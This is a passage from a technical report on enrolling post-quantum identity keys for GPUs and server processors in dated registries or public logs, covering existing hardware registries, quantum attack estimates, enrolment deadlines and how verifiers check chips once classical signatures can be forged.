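| The ML-DSA-87 public key | 2,592 bytes | About 26 GB |
| The whole enrolment statement | About 18 KB | About 180 GB |

The operator can store the tree's inner hashes, which take up another 320 MB, or recompute them when needed. An inclusion proof in a tree of 10 million entries needs up to 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, because 10 million lies between $2^{23}$ (about 8.4 million) and $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million).

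The signatures on the tree heads add little data. A tree head with an ML-DSA-87 signature from the log and ML-DSA-44 signatures from five witnesses takes about 17 KB. Publishing one every hour would add about 150 MB a year, however many chips enrol.

A public log needs only the hash of each enrolment statement, but the statement can't be recovered from its hash. If the owner loses the only copy, the log entry can no longer be used to prove when a particular key was enrolled. The owner and the maker should therefore each keep the full statement with its inclusion proof and a signed tree head. These take about 36 KB per chip, so the records for 100,000 chips fit on a USB stick.

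### A closed registry or a public log

A registry is simpler to run than a log. The operator keeps a database, checks each enrolment, answers questions about individual chips, and corrects mistakes by editing the entry. But the operator can also alter or delete honest entries and insert backdated ones, and outsiders cannot detect these changes. That may be acceptable to an owner who checks only its own chips, but a registry is a poor basis for an export-control scheme if the operator stands to benefit from what the records show.

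A public log limits the operator's ability to tamper with old entries, but someone still has to check new ones by inspecting the chip, comparing serial numbers and rejecting false enrolments. If the log accepts anything anyone sends, a forger can fill it with false enrolments while the old signatures can still be trusted.

Both designs must also guard against an operator who shows different lists to different people. A registry operator could tell an inspector that a chip is enrolled in Virginia and tell a customer that it is enrolled in Singapore. The operator of a log without witnesses could do much the same by maintaining two trees, each with valid inclusion proofs. Witnesses prevent this by refusing to sign a tree head that conflicts with one they have already signed, but they protect only verifiers who require their signatures as well as the operator's.

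Privacy is the best argument for a closed registry. Cloud companies may not want competitors to know how many GPUs they have or where they keep them. Logging hashes instead of statements helps only if the hashed data are hard to guess. Anyone can hash ten million possible serial numbers in seconds and look for matches. The operator should therefore add a random 32-byte value to each statement before hashing it and let the owner decide who sees that value.

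The number and timing of entries can still reveal the size of a fleet. An owner can hide this by building a private hash tree over its own chips and logging only the tree head. A chip in a fleet of 100,000 then needs 17 hashes to connect it to the owner's tree head and at most 24 more to connect that head to a public log with up to 16 million entries. The proof takes about 1.3 KB. But outsiders can then no longer count enrolments or notice that two owners have enrolled the same chip. A regulator who needs to do either would have to receive the statements privately and check them against the public tree head.

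Correcting errors is harder in a log. In the earlier example of GPU 4471, the registry suspended two conflicting keys and later restored one. A log operator can't remove the false entry, only add a new one that withdraws it. The inclusion proof for the original entry still works, and it doesn't show whether the entry was later withdrawn. A verifier who checks only that proof would accept a key that the registry has rejected.

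Combining the two solves most of this. A registry controls who may enrol and keeps the current status of each chip, and a public log records a hash of every version of the registry. This structure is called a log-backed map. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* compares its public software log to the log-backed map that lets iMessage users check one another's keys. The operator of such a hardware registry could keep the details private and correct mistakes, but couldn't later deny what the registry contained on a given day.

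### Hardware registries that already exist

Several organisations already keep registries of server hardware, for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that attestation shows which code a processor runs but not where the processor is. The location matters because someone with physical access to the machine may be able to steal its keys.

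Two attacks in autumn 2025 showed that such a theft can be cheap. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of them, TEE.fail, needed about $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes. The attackers then forged an Intel processor's report containing meaningless measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind outside what their products protect against. Customers therefore want evidence that a processor is in a guarded data centre, and a registry can provide some.

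**Google's confidential host registry** is the easiest to use. A verifier takes the platform identifier from the processor's Intel certificate and looks it up at a public web address. The example in Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* returns only a zone, "us-central1", and a time in February 2026. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, has built the lookup into its verification software, though it would prefer a scheme that other hosting companies could also use.

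A match shows that Google lists the processor as its own, but not when the processor first joined the fleet, because the time given is when its certificates were last provisioned. The example contains no signature or inclusion proof, so someone who saves it can't prove that it came from Google. To make enrolment dates provable, Google would have to publish dated entries that it can't overwrite.

**Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement** lets any owner make a similar statement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed file that ties one platform's identifier to a named owner. The signer is the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, not Intel. The verifier compares the identifier in the file with the one in the processor's attestation. The scheme is still new. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, an Intel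 forum post by Benny_Intel, announced a first version of the tool that extracts the identifiers.

The signer writes the start and end dates in these endorsements, so the dates don't prove when the file was created. Intel's tool makes each endorsement valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke one early. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Verifiers must also reject an endorsement once the signer's certificates have expired. This rule is sensible for checking a machine today, but it causes problems for evidence that should still be accepted in 2040.

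A factory reset gives the platform a new identifier and makes its old endorsements useless. This helps after a key theft, but it could also let an owner enrol the same platform again as a new one. An enrolment log therefore shouldn't use the identifier alone to enforce its limit of one enrolment per chip.

zkVerify (2025), a member of the **Proof of Cloud alliance**, describes the alliance's public, append-only registry, which links the identifiers of Intel and AMD processors to the buildings where they run. Several member organisations check and sign each entry after audits, site visits or direct attestations. At the first ceremony, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, using random challenges and comparing hashes of the results.

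Having several signers protects against one dishonest member, which neither Google's registry nor an ordinary ownership endorsement does. But an outsider can judge an entry only if the members publish what they checked, and a live attestation by itself doesn't show which building a machine is in. zkVerify doesn't specify what evidence a site visit has to produce, or how often members return. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs is also much larger than five machines, so members would probably have to rely on the hosting company's inventory there.

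Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap* makes that reliance its main criticism of all such schemes. An entry records what the provider's inventory contained at one moment. A dishonest operator could later carry an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would keep passing until its endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory. With Intel's default, that could take almost five years. The paper adds that different companies may make the hardware, assemble it, run the building and maintain the software, so a mistake or lie by any of them can end up in the registry.

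**Apple's Private Cloud Compute**, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone, has the most thorough vetting described by any of these operators. Before sealing each server, Apple inventories its parts and takes high-resolution images of them. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret inside that server's chip, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one.

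An outside auditor also examines the provisioning process, and Apple publishes an audit report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. The auditor tests whether Apple's controls worked over that period, but doesn't give outsiders a list of servers to check for themselves. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach object that the process still doesn't allow independent verification. Their criticism is fair, although a regular audit is more than the other registries offer.

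In June 2026 Apple came closer to a public log of hardware. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres, and that Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved, which others can verify cryptographically. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs among that hardware, so Apple's ledger is the only one of the four that appears to cover AI accelerators as well as the processors beside them. Apple's announcement doesn't explain what an entry contains or which signatures protect the ledger.

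None of these operators describes recording a post-quantum key for each chip, which limits how long their registries will be useful. Google's registry and Intel's endorsements apply to an identifier that the verifier reads from a classically signed certificate. After the forgery date, an attacker anywhere could pass the lookup by putting a listed identifier in a forged certificate.

The remedy is to add a hash of the enrolled key to each entry and log the entry before that date. Google could add a field to its own records. Intel's format is stricter. Bronk and colleagues require anyone who needs extra content to publish a separate profile, so owners would need a new version of the endorsement or a second file alongside it.

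## When enrolment must close, and chips that miss it

A provable enrolment date helps only if verifiers know which dates to accept. Nobody can know in advance when quantum computers will be able to forge the chips' signatures, so the closing date is a judgement about how large a quantum computer the attack needs and how quickly the machines are improving.

### What it takes to break a key

Today's quantum bits, or physical qubits, make errors far too often for a long calculation. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains that engineers combine many of them into one logical qubit and repeatedly find and fix its errors. Estimates also count Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit when two others are both 1, because their number largely determines the running time.

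Google's estimate is for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, calculate that 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates are enough to break it. With superconducting qubits that fail about once in 1,000 operations, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take about 18 minutes. The team published a proof that it has such circuits but withheld the circuits. An open design with similar requirements appeared about three months later, in June, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

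The quantum computer maker IonQ proposes a much smaller and slower machine. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 19,397 trapped ions (charged atoms held in electric fields) could attack the same curve in 25.7 days. Each attempt has an estimated 63% chance of success, so one key would take about 41 days on average. A critique, *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026), points out that researchers have shown the required gate accuracy only on two ions. The conservative bound in IonQ's paper implies that practically every run would fail if gates failed twice as often as assumed.

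Alice & Bob, a French company, builds "cat qubits", superconducting circuits in which one of the two basic kinds of error is very rare. Error correction can then deal mainly with the other kind, which takes fewer qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking secp256k1 would take 29,588 cat qubits and breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593. The RSA figure requires each qubit to go about 100 years without the rare error, far longer than anyone has measured. If each went only an hour without it, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

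| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | secp256k1 | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Häner and colleagues | secp256k1 | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | secp256k1 | 29,588 | About 1 hour |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

One objection to such figures is that they assume hardware without defects, as Ivezic (2026) argues in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* about an influential 2025 estimate by Google's Craig Gidney that fewer than a million qubits could break RSA-2048. On the 120-qubit IBM processor that Drouet, Kolesnikow and colleagues (2026) used in *Error correction on an array of superconducting qubits with defective components*, the typical two-qubit gate failed about 0.3% of the time and the worst about 17%. They couldn't fit even a small standard error-correcting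 code on the chip without including a defective part. In one test, rearranging the code to avoid the defective parts cut its error rate from 4.49% to 1.62% per round.

Defects therefore make an attack harder, but engineers can work around many of them. When a code has an isolated broken connection, the workarounds in *LUCI in the Surface Code with Dropouts* keep its full protection against qubit errors but halve its protection against errors that build up over time. The objection applies mainly to qubits at fixed places on a chip. IonQ's design includes a reservoir of spare ions, although the machine would still have to keep all its gates accurate for weeks.

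Meanwhile, estimates of the quantum hardware needed to break RSA-2048 keep falling. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives a billion physical qubits in 2012 and 20 million in 2019, and Gidney's later figure is under a million. These reductions came from better algorithms and error correction, with no change in the assumed hardware. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* used a language model to find circuits that need fewer Toffoli gates. They need about 950 million with 2,919 logical qubits, while the best figure in a competing paper is 2.5 billion with 1,806 logical qubits. A closing date based on current estimates therefore needs a margin for further reductions.

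### Larger keys gain little time

Many of the chips use larger keys than these estimates cover. Caliptra and AMD's server processors use the 384-bit curve P-384, and the driver for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs supplies firmware signatures made with RSA-3072. Nobody appears to have published an equally optimised estimate for either, so the quantum computing resources needed to break them have to be estimated by scaling up from the smaller cases.

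For elliptic curves, the number of logical qubits grows in proportion to the key length $n$. Babbush and colleagues need about $4.5n$ in their most compact design, or roughly 1,700 for P-384. The number of gates grows roughly as $n^3$, according to *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026), which gives

$$\left(\frac{384}{256}\right)^3 \approx 3.4$$

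times as many gates for P-384 as for a 256-bit curve.

The Bitcoin curve, secp256k1, also uses a prime that makes the arithmetic unusually easy. The open design from June takes 58 million Toffoli gates for secp256k1 but 84 million for a general 256-bit prime. Multiplying 84 million by 3.4 gives about 280 million for P-384, which would take a little over an hour at the speed Google assumes. IonQ's machine would need about four months per attempt, and stronger error correction to run that long.

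These figures are rough. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (2025) gives much higher figures for 384 bits, at 7,528 logical qubits and 4.2 billion Toffoli gates. Most of the difference probably comes from the 2026 optimisation of 256-bit circuits.

RSA scales in much the same way. Gidney's method in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) uses a little over half as many logical qubits as the key has bits, and the work again grows roughly as the cube of the key length. Alice & Bob's design would then take about 11 days to break RSA-3072, instead of three for RSA-2048, and need about one and a half times as many qubits.

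A company that can build a quantum computer large enough to break P-256 could probably build one that breaks P-384 soon afterwards. IonQ's roadmap goes from 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 to 20,000 in 2028, a bigger increase than the move from P-256 to P-384 requires. It would therefore be unwise to give P-384 chips a later closing date because their keys are longer.

A slow quantum computer is still dangerous, because an attacker can use it to break the maker's provisioner key and then certify any number of false chips. At 41 days per key, breaking the keys of 100,000 chips would take 11,000 years, but breaking the provisioner key would take no longer than breaking one chip's key. The closing date for enrolment should therefore depend on the weakest key in the certificate chain.

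### Where the machines stand

No existing machine comes close to these requirements. Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World. The largest number anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on a quantum device is still 15, as IonQ's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (2026) notes.

Logical qubits are a better measure of progress, but not all of them are error-corrected. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits in autumn 2026. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that its code could only detect errors, not correct them. A machine that can't correct errors has to restart at each one, so it can't finish an attack that takes days.

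Accuracy is further behind than size. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. According to Naru News, the 73 qubits involved were protecting stored information, not calculating. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 takes about 1,400 logical qubits whose hardest gates fail less than about once in five billion operations. Storage rounds and gates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is several orders of magnitude.

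The enrolment window could close quickly. Westerbaan (2026), in *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat*, argues that the failure of quantum computers to factor anything above 15 is little comfort, because error correction has a large fixed overhead, so a machine needs most of the equipment for a serious attack before it can do even a modest one. Babbush and colleagues similarly warn that very little time may separate the first break of a 32-bit elliptic curve from the first break of a 256-bit one.

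IonQ has the most aggressive timetable here, with a machine of the size in its paper on its roadmap for around 2028. But the logical error rate IonQ promises in the roadmap is below $10^{-7}$, while the memory in the attack design has to reach about $10^{-11}$ per cycle. An attack in 2028 therefore seems unlikely, but the risk is still large enough to consider when choosing a date for keys that may have to last until 2040.

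### Official and corporate deadlines

Governments and companies have already set dates for abandoning the old algorithms. President Trump signed two executive orders on quantum technology on 22 June 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). One of them sets deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the government's high-value and high-impact systems, according to a vendor's press release, Qtonic Quantum's *Quantum Threat to Encryption is Now a Federal Procurement Issue*. The White House budget office then told agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October, NIST published guidance on which systems to move first to meet the 2031 date (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

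The federal dates fall between the 2029 target of Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt and NIST's 2035 limit for ECDSA.

Nobody chose these dates with enrolment in mind, and 2035 would be a bad date to close it. Migration deadlines mark when systems should stop using old signatures for new work. But someone checking an enrolment much later has to be convinced that the old signature was still trustworthy when the chip made it, so enrolment should close before the main migration deadlines.

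The end of 2028 looks like a sensible closing date. It gives owners two years to enrol and comes before even the 2029 corporate targets. A cautious verifier could choose the end of 2027, especially for chips with 256-bit keys, but would exclude many chips whose makers hadn't yet released the firmware.

### Why not wait for an announcement

Whoever first breaks a 256-bit curve has good reasons to keep it secret. An intelligence agency could read its rivals' traffic and forge their software updates for as long as those rivals kept using the old keys. Even companies that publish their estimates are becoming more secretive. Google and IonQ both withheld their circuits. Babbush and colleagues expect research programmes to reveal less as they get closer to a working machine, and think latecomers might catch up quickly with stolen designs.

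Cryptocurrency thefts could give some warning that quantum computers can forge signatures. More than 1.7 million bitcoins sit behind public keys that anyone can read, which makes them an obvious target. The Google team writes that the first such machines "may first be detected on the blockchain rather than announced". Bitcoin's curve is easier to break than P-384, so thefts could start before anyone can forge P-384 signatures. But an agency that wanted to forge chip identities could leave the coins alone to avoid revealing that it had such a machine.

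Waiting for proof that signatures can be forged also risks leaving enrolment open after forgery becomes possible. An attacker could then enrol a false key for every chip that hasn't enrolled yet, and each forged statement would get a genuine date in the log. Checking signatures later wouldn't reveal the forgeries, so the remedy is to reject every enrolment from that period, including the honest ones.

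### Moving the cut-off back

Dated records let verifiers correct the closing date later. Verifiers keep a cut-off, the latest date on which they trust an enrolment made with an old key alone. The cut-off is initially the closing date. If evidence emerges that somebody could forge signatures earlier than expected, verifiers move the cut-off to an earlier date and discard only the entries dated after it.

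Suppose enrolment closes on 31 December 2028 and three GPUs enrol before then. In 2033, leaked documents show that a government laboratory could forge P-384 signatures from August 2028. Verifiers move the cut-off to 30 June 2028, which leaves a month's margin.

| GPU | Date the log can prove | Cut-off 31 December 2028 | Cut-off 30 June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 September 2027 | Accept | Accept |
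| B | 3 February 2028 | Accept | Accept |
| C | 20 November 2028 | Accept | Reject |

GPU C may well be genuine, but its enrolment no longer proves it, so its owner has to treat it as a chip that missed the deadline. If more documents later moved the forgery date earlier, to January 2028, GPU B would fail too.

Without dated records, the verifiers would have to reject all three, because they couldn't tell them from backdated forgeries.

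Verifiers must date an enrolment by its tree head, even if the statement carries an earlier date. If GPU C signed its statement in May 2028 but its owner didn't submit it to the log until November, verifiers must still reject it. Owners should submit enrolments the day they are signed, and logs should publish tree heads at least daily, because verifiers must assume that each entry was made at the latest possible time.

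A replacement key keeps the date of the original enrolment. If GPU B used its enrolled key to certify a new one in 2031, the new key would still depend on the February 2028 entry, because the 2031 certification did not need an old signature. The chip's owner should keep the whole chain of statements.

Verifiers can use different cut-offs. A company that checks its own GPUs could accept GPU C based on its delivery records, while an export-control agency rejects it. A verifier can also set separate cut-offs for different algorithms, so that news of a broken 256-bit curve doesn't have to immediately invalidate every RSA-3072 enrolment.

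Moving the cut-off later is much harder to justify. It would require evidence that nobody had a quantum computer able to forge the signatures during the extra months, and such a machine could have been kept secret. The log can still record enrolment attempts made after the closing date, marked as late, in case other evidence turns up to support them.

### How quickly a fleet can enrol

Even with a good closing date, a slow roll-out can leave many chips behind. If a fraction $p$ of the remaining chips enrols each week, the share still missing after $w$ weeks is

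$$(1-p)^w.$$

If 2% of the remaining chips enrol each week, about 35% are still unenrolled after one year and 12% after two. At 5% a week, 7% are unenrolled after one year. Fewer chips enrol each week as fewer remain, so reaching 99% takes more than four years at 2% a week and about 21 months at 5%.

For a fleet of 100,000 chips that starts on 1 July 2027, the numbers still missing are roughly:

| Weekly rate | 30 June 2028 | 31 December 2028 | 30 June 2029 |
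|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of those remaining | 35,000 | 21,000 | 12,000 |
| 5% of those remaining | 7,000 | 1,800 | 500 |

The table also shows the effect of moving the cut-off earlier. If verifiers move it from December back to June 2028, as in the example, the number of chips that miss it rises from 21,000 to 35,000 in the slower fleet, because about 14,000 chips that enrolled before the original cut-off lose their status. In the faster fleet, about 5,000 chips lose theirs. Enrolling early protects an owner against a mistake in the closing date as well as against missing it.

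This formula describes a roll-out in which people enrol chips when they get round to it. An owner who instead schedules 2% of the *original* fleet every week, or 2,000 chips, finishes in 50 weeks. Large data centres already take servers out of service in batches for maintenance, so a fixed schedule should be realistic for chips that are running.

If 3% of the fleet isn't running because it is broken, in storage or in transit, those 3,000 chips will still be missing however fast the others enrol. Owners should start with chips that are about to go into storage or change hands, since these will be the hardest to reach later. Makers could help by including enrolment in a routine firmware update, so that owners don't need a separate maintenance visit.

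### Re-inspection and replacement

A chip that misses the closing date needs evidence that doesn't depend on its old signature. The simplest source is an on-site inspection like the one for disputed enrolments, except that the inspector also installs firmware from a trusted copy and signs the enrolment with the inspector's own post-quantum key. This works for any chip that could have enrolled on time, provided the inspector can be sure which firmware is running.

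The inspector can't rely on the old key to identify the chip, because an impostor device could hold a copy computed with Shor's algorithm. The inspector has to check the hardware instead, using its markings, images of the circuit board, and tests that a cheaper chip would fail. The result shows only that the chip was genuine on the day of the inspection, not where it was before.

If an inspection takes 20 minutes, inspecting 12,000 missing chips takes 4,000 hours, or about a year's work for two people. That labour costs little compared with the chips. The harder part is finding an inspector whom all the verifiers trust and the owner will let in, which may be difficult when the chips are in another country.

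Replacing a chip avoids these problems if the new one leaves the factory with a post-quantum identity key, as Caliptra 2.x allows. Replacement is expensive if the old chip has years of use left, but it costs almost nothing extra if the owner was going to retire that chip anyway. The owner can also move the old chip to work that doesn't need attestation. For export control, replacement isn't enough, because somebody still has to account for the old chip.

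### Proving knowledge of an older secret

Some chips could in principle enrol late without an inspector. *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (2023) developed the idea for cryptocurrency owners who fail to move their coins in time. It works when the old private key was derived from an earlier secret $s$ through a one-way function. A quantum computer can recover the private key from the public key $Q$, but it can't work back to $s$. Only the real chip holds $s$, so it can still identify itself by proving that it holds a value from which $Q$ can be derived. The proof must not reveal $s$, because anyone who saw $s$ could produce the same proof.

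The paper builds this proof with PICNIC, a signature scheme that can turn any suitable one-way function into a post-quantum signature. In the basic version, the signer splits $s$ into three random-looking shares and calculates the function as if three separate parties were each working on one share. It then takes these steps:

1. It publishes a hash of each party's record of the calculation.
2. It hashes those values together with the message. The result determines which two of the three records it must reveal.
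3. The verifier checks that the two records agree with each other and with the published hashes.

Two shares give away nothing about $s$. Somebody who doesn't know $s$ has to cheat in at least one place, and the choice of records exposes this at least a third of the time. With 438 repetitions, a cheat's chance of success falls to

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{438} \approx 2^{-256},$$

which leaves enough security against Grover's algorithm. For late enrolment, the message would be the usual enrolment statement, including the new public key.

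The proof is large because it covers every step of the function. One block of SHA-256 has about 22,600 AND operations, and each adds one bit per repetition, so the proof for one block takes about 1.2 MB. A KDF based on HMAC needs at least four blocks, or about 5 MB. That is too large for daily attestation but acceptable for something a chip does once. The chip can save memory by calculating the repetitions one at a time.

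Access to $s$ is the real obstacle. The firmware needs the actual bits of the secret to construct the proof, and security hardware usually exists to keep firmware away from them:

- **Caliptra 1.x** derives its identity key in the right way, but updatable firmware can't read the device secret or the key vault, so signature lifting appears impossible.
- **NVIDIA's H100** has its private identity key in fuses. If NVIDIA chose that key at random, there is no earlier secret to prove. The attestation key does come from a fused secret, but it is unclear whether any updatable firmware can read it.
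- **AMD's server processors** look more suitable, because firmware derives their attestation keys, but with version binding, forged firmware might obtain the same secret and produce the same proof.

Signature lifting will therefore probably help few of the chips now in service. A designer could support it on future chips by putting the proof code in the boot ROM, but it would be simpler to give those chips a post-quantum key from the start.

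Even a suitable chip needs a dated record of its old public key from before the forgery date. The proof shows that the chip holds the secret behind $Q$, but not that $Q$ belongs to a genuine chip. An attacker could choose a new $s$, calculate a matching $Q$, and forge the maker's certificate for it. Makers can prevent this by logging a hash of every old public key from their factory records now. They don't need to update or even switch on the chips, so the record can include chips in warehouses that are likely to miss the closing date.

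## Checking an enrolled chip once old signatures can be forged

Suppose a bank rents GPU B in 2035, when verifiers accept enrolments dated up to 30 June 2028. GPU B is the chip from the earlier example, which enrolled on 3 February 2028. By 2035 an attacker with a quantum computer can calculate its old private key, so a valid classical certificate chain is no longer evidence that the chip is genuine. The bank's verifier has to rely on the dated record and the new key.

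### The verifier's routine

The cloud company supplies the enrolment statement and its inclusion proof. The verifier then takes seven steps:

1. Find a tree head backed by post-quantum signatures or by a copy that somebody saved at the time. If the only support is an RSA or elliptic-curve signature, the check stops. The chip may be genuine, but nothing proves when it enrolled.
2. Check the inclusion proof, then confirm that the statement names this chip, contains this new key and carries valid signatures by both keys. A failure means that somebody changed the statement or sent the wrong one.
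3. Reject the entry if its date is after the cut-off. A late entry may be honest, but a forger could have made it, so the chip needs an inspection.
4. Send a fresh random challenge. Silence usually means a fault, though the operator may no longer have the chip. A report that contains an earlier challenge is a replay.
5. Check the new key's signature on the report. If it fails, the device that answered doesn't hold the enrolled key. It could be an impostor, or a firmware update could have changed the real chip's key.
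6. Compare the measurements with the reference values. A mismatch means that the chip is running firmware the verifier doesn't recognise, which may be malicious or just newer than the verifier's list.
7. Check that nobody has revoked the new key. A revoked key must fail even if every other step passed. If no answer arrives, the verifier should withhold approval until it gets one.

If the enrolled key certifies a second key for daily reports, as recommended earlier, step 5 covers both signatures.

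The first three steps concern the past, so the bank can do them once and store the result until the cut-off moves. It has to repeat the other four at every check.

Software for the first three steps could include the tree heads it needs. Two years of daily tree heads would fit easily in a verifier program. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) describes a similar approach for websites, in which browsers receive occasional tree heads, called landmarks, in advance.

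Step 2 is easy to get wrong, because a proof can be valid for the wrong entry. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes such a bug in Cosign, a tool that checks software signatures against Sigstore's log. Cosign has to compare the log entry with the software, key and signature it is checking. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen signing key could attach any genuine entry from the log, and the key's owner would find no record there of the attacker's signature. In a chip verifier, the same mistake would let an impostor use another chip's enrolment.

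The verifier should also report which step failed, since a slow server and a forged signature need different responses. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of the company's present check, with separate entries for the challenge, the report's signature, the measurements and the state of each certificate chain. It also lists a warning for certificates on hold, which would suit a chip whose enrolment is disputed. Intel (2026), whose attestation service forwards GPU reports to NVIDIA, warns that the challenge can expire while NVIDIA's service is slow, and recommends trying again.

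### What the guarantee depends on

If all seven steps pass, the bank can conclude that the chip that enrolled in 2028 has just answered, and that its report about its firmware is true. The argument has six premises:

1. A genuine chip made the new key.
2. The private key never left that chip.
3. The record dates from before the forgery date.
4. Verifiers refuse chips that have no such record.
5. Nobody can break the new signature scheme or the hash function behind the log.
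6. The firmware that uses the key is honest.

The early date shows that nobody forged the old signature with a quantum computer. If a genuine chip made the key and kept it, and the new scheme remains unbroken, only that chip can answer the challenge. If its firmware is also honest, the answer is accurate. Refusing unrecorded chips matters because a forger who can still use the old check does not need to pass the new one.

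Checking the signatures later would not reveal a false enrolment made with a stolen old key, so the first premise depends on the inspections and inventory matching done at enrolment.

A leak of the new key is also hard to notice, because the thief and the real chip both pass the check. The best clue might be two answers using the same key from distant places at nearly the same time, but separate verifiers would have to compare records to spot it. The registry can then revoke the key, though the chip would need an inspection before it could get another.

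A mistake about the forgery date is the easiest failure to repair, since verifiers can move the cut-off back.

The premise that verifiers refuse unrecorded chips is the most likely to fail through neglect, because somebody has to change the policy in every verifier and the old certificates won't expire soon enough to force the change. In Intel's sample report for two Blackwell GPUs, the certificate chains that identify the chips are valid until 31 December 9999. A verifier that nobody updates could go on accepting forged chips indefinitely.

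Web browsers have already solved a similar problem. The Chrome Root Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes a rule called SCTNotAfter, which Chrome can apply to a certificate authority it no longer trusts. Chrome still accepts certificates that the authority issued before a set date, but shows a warning for later ones. It takes each certificate's date from transparency logs, so the authority can't get round the rule by backdating. Administrators can also simulate a cut-off before it takes effect. A similar trial mode would let fleet owners find the chips that were about to fail while there was still time to enrol them.

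A break in ML-DSA would let an attacker forge the everyday keys, which is the reason for enrolling a reserve key. Verifiers can get a little extra protection by asking for the old key's signature alongside the new one. Somebody who broke ML-DSA on an ordinary computer would then also need a quantum computer to impersonate a chip. On a slow machine like the one IonQ proposes, breaking each chip's old key would take weeks. Breaking the maker's key instead would not avoid this work, because the enrolment record fixes which old key belongs to which chip. A fast quantum computer would remove most of this protection, so the extra signature is only a supplement.

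Firmware could sign false measurements with a valid key. This doesn't require a forged firmware signature, since a bug in a genuine release might be enough. Verifiers therefore need to be able to reject particular firmware versions as well as particular chips.

### Three attackers

Suppose three attackers have each recovered one private key with a quantum computer. The first has the old key of a single chip, the second has the maker's certificate-authority key, and the third has the elliptic-curve key the log once used to sign its tree heads.

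For enrolled chips, the table assumes that verifiers follow the routine above. For unenrolled chips, it assumes that verifiers still accept an old key on its own, because verifiers that required more would reject both the real chip and the forger.

| Recovered key | Enrolled chips | Unenrolled chips |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's old key | Can sign old-style reports in that chip's name. Cannot answer with its new key, or enrol a different key before the cut-off | Can impersonate that chip. Cannot impersonate any other |
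| The maker's certificate-authority key | Can certify a false key for any chip. Cannot make it match the key in the record | Can impersonate any chip and invent chips that never existed. Cannot give them an early enrolment date |
| The log's old signing key | Can sign a false tree head. Cannot add post-quantum signatures or change the copies that others saved | Can put a false entry in a false tree. Cannot forge the chip's own signature on the entry |

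Enrolment removes most of the advantage an attacker gets from holding the maker's key. A forged certificate for GPU B may have the right serial number and a certificate chain that verifies, but the bank's verifier compares the key in the certificate with the one GPU B enrolled in 2028 and rejects the certificate because the two don't match.

An attacker who has only the log's old key can do almost no harm, because a false enrolment also needs a signature by the chip's old key. But anyone who can break one of these keys can probably break the others, given time. With both the maker's key and the log's key, an attacker could invent a chip, forge its enrolment statement and place it in a tree dated 2027. Only a verifier that required a post-quantum signature or a saved copy of the tree head would reject that chip.

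A fourth attacker can sign firmware. This attacker doesn't have to steal an identity, because the genuine chip might run the attacker's firmware and sign whatever the attacker wants. The next section covers this case.

### Reference values

A chip with a sound new key can still fail to protect anyone if the rest of the check relies on old signatures. NVIDIA's GPU attestation is an example. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper as supported platforms, so the same concern applies to three generations of hardware.

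Gu and colleagues explain that the verifier for an H100 reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's report, then downloads from NVIDIA a signed file of reference values for each.

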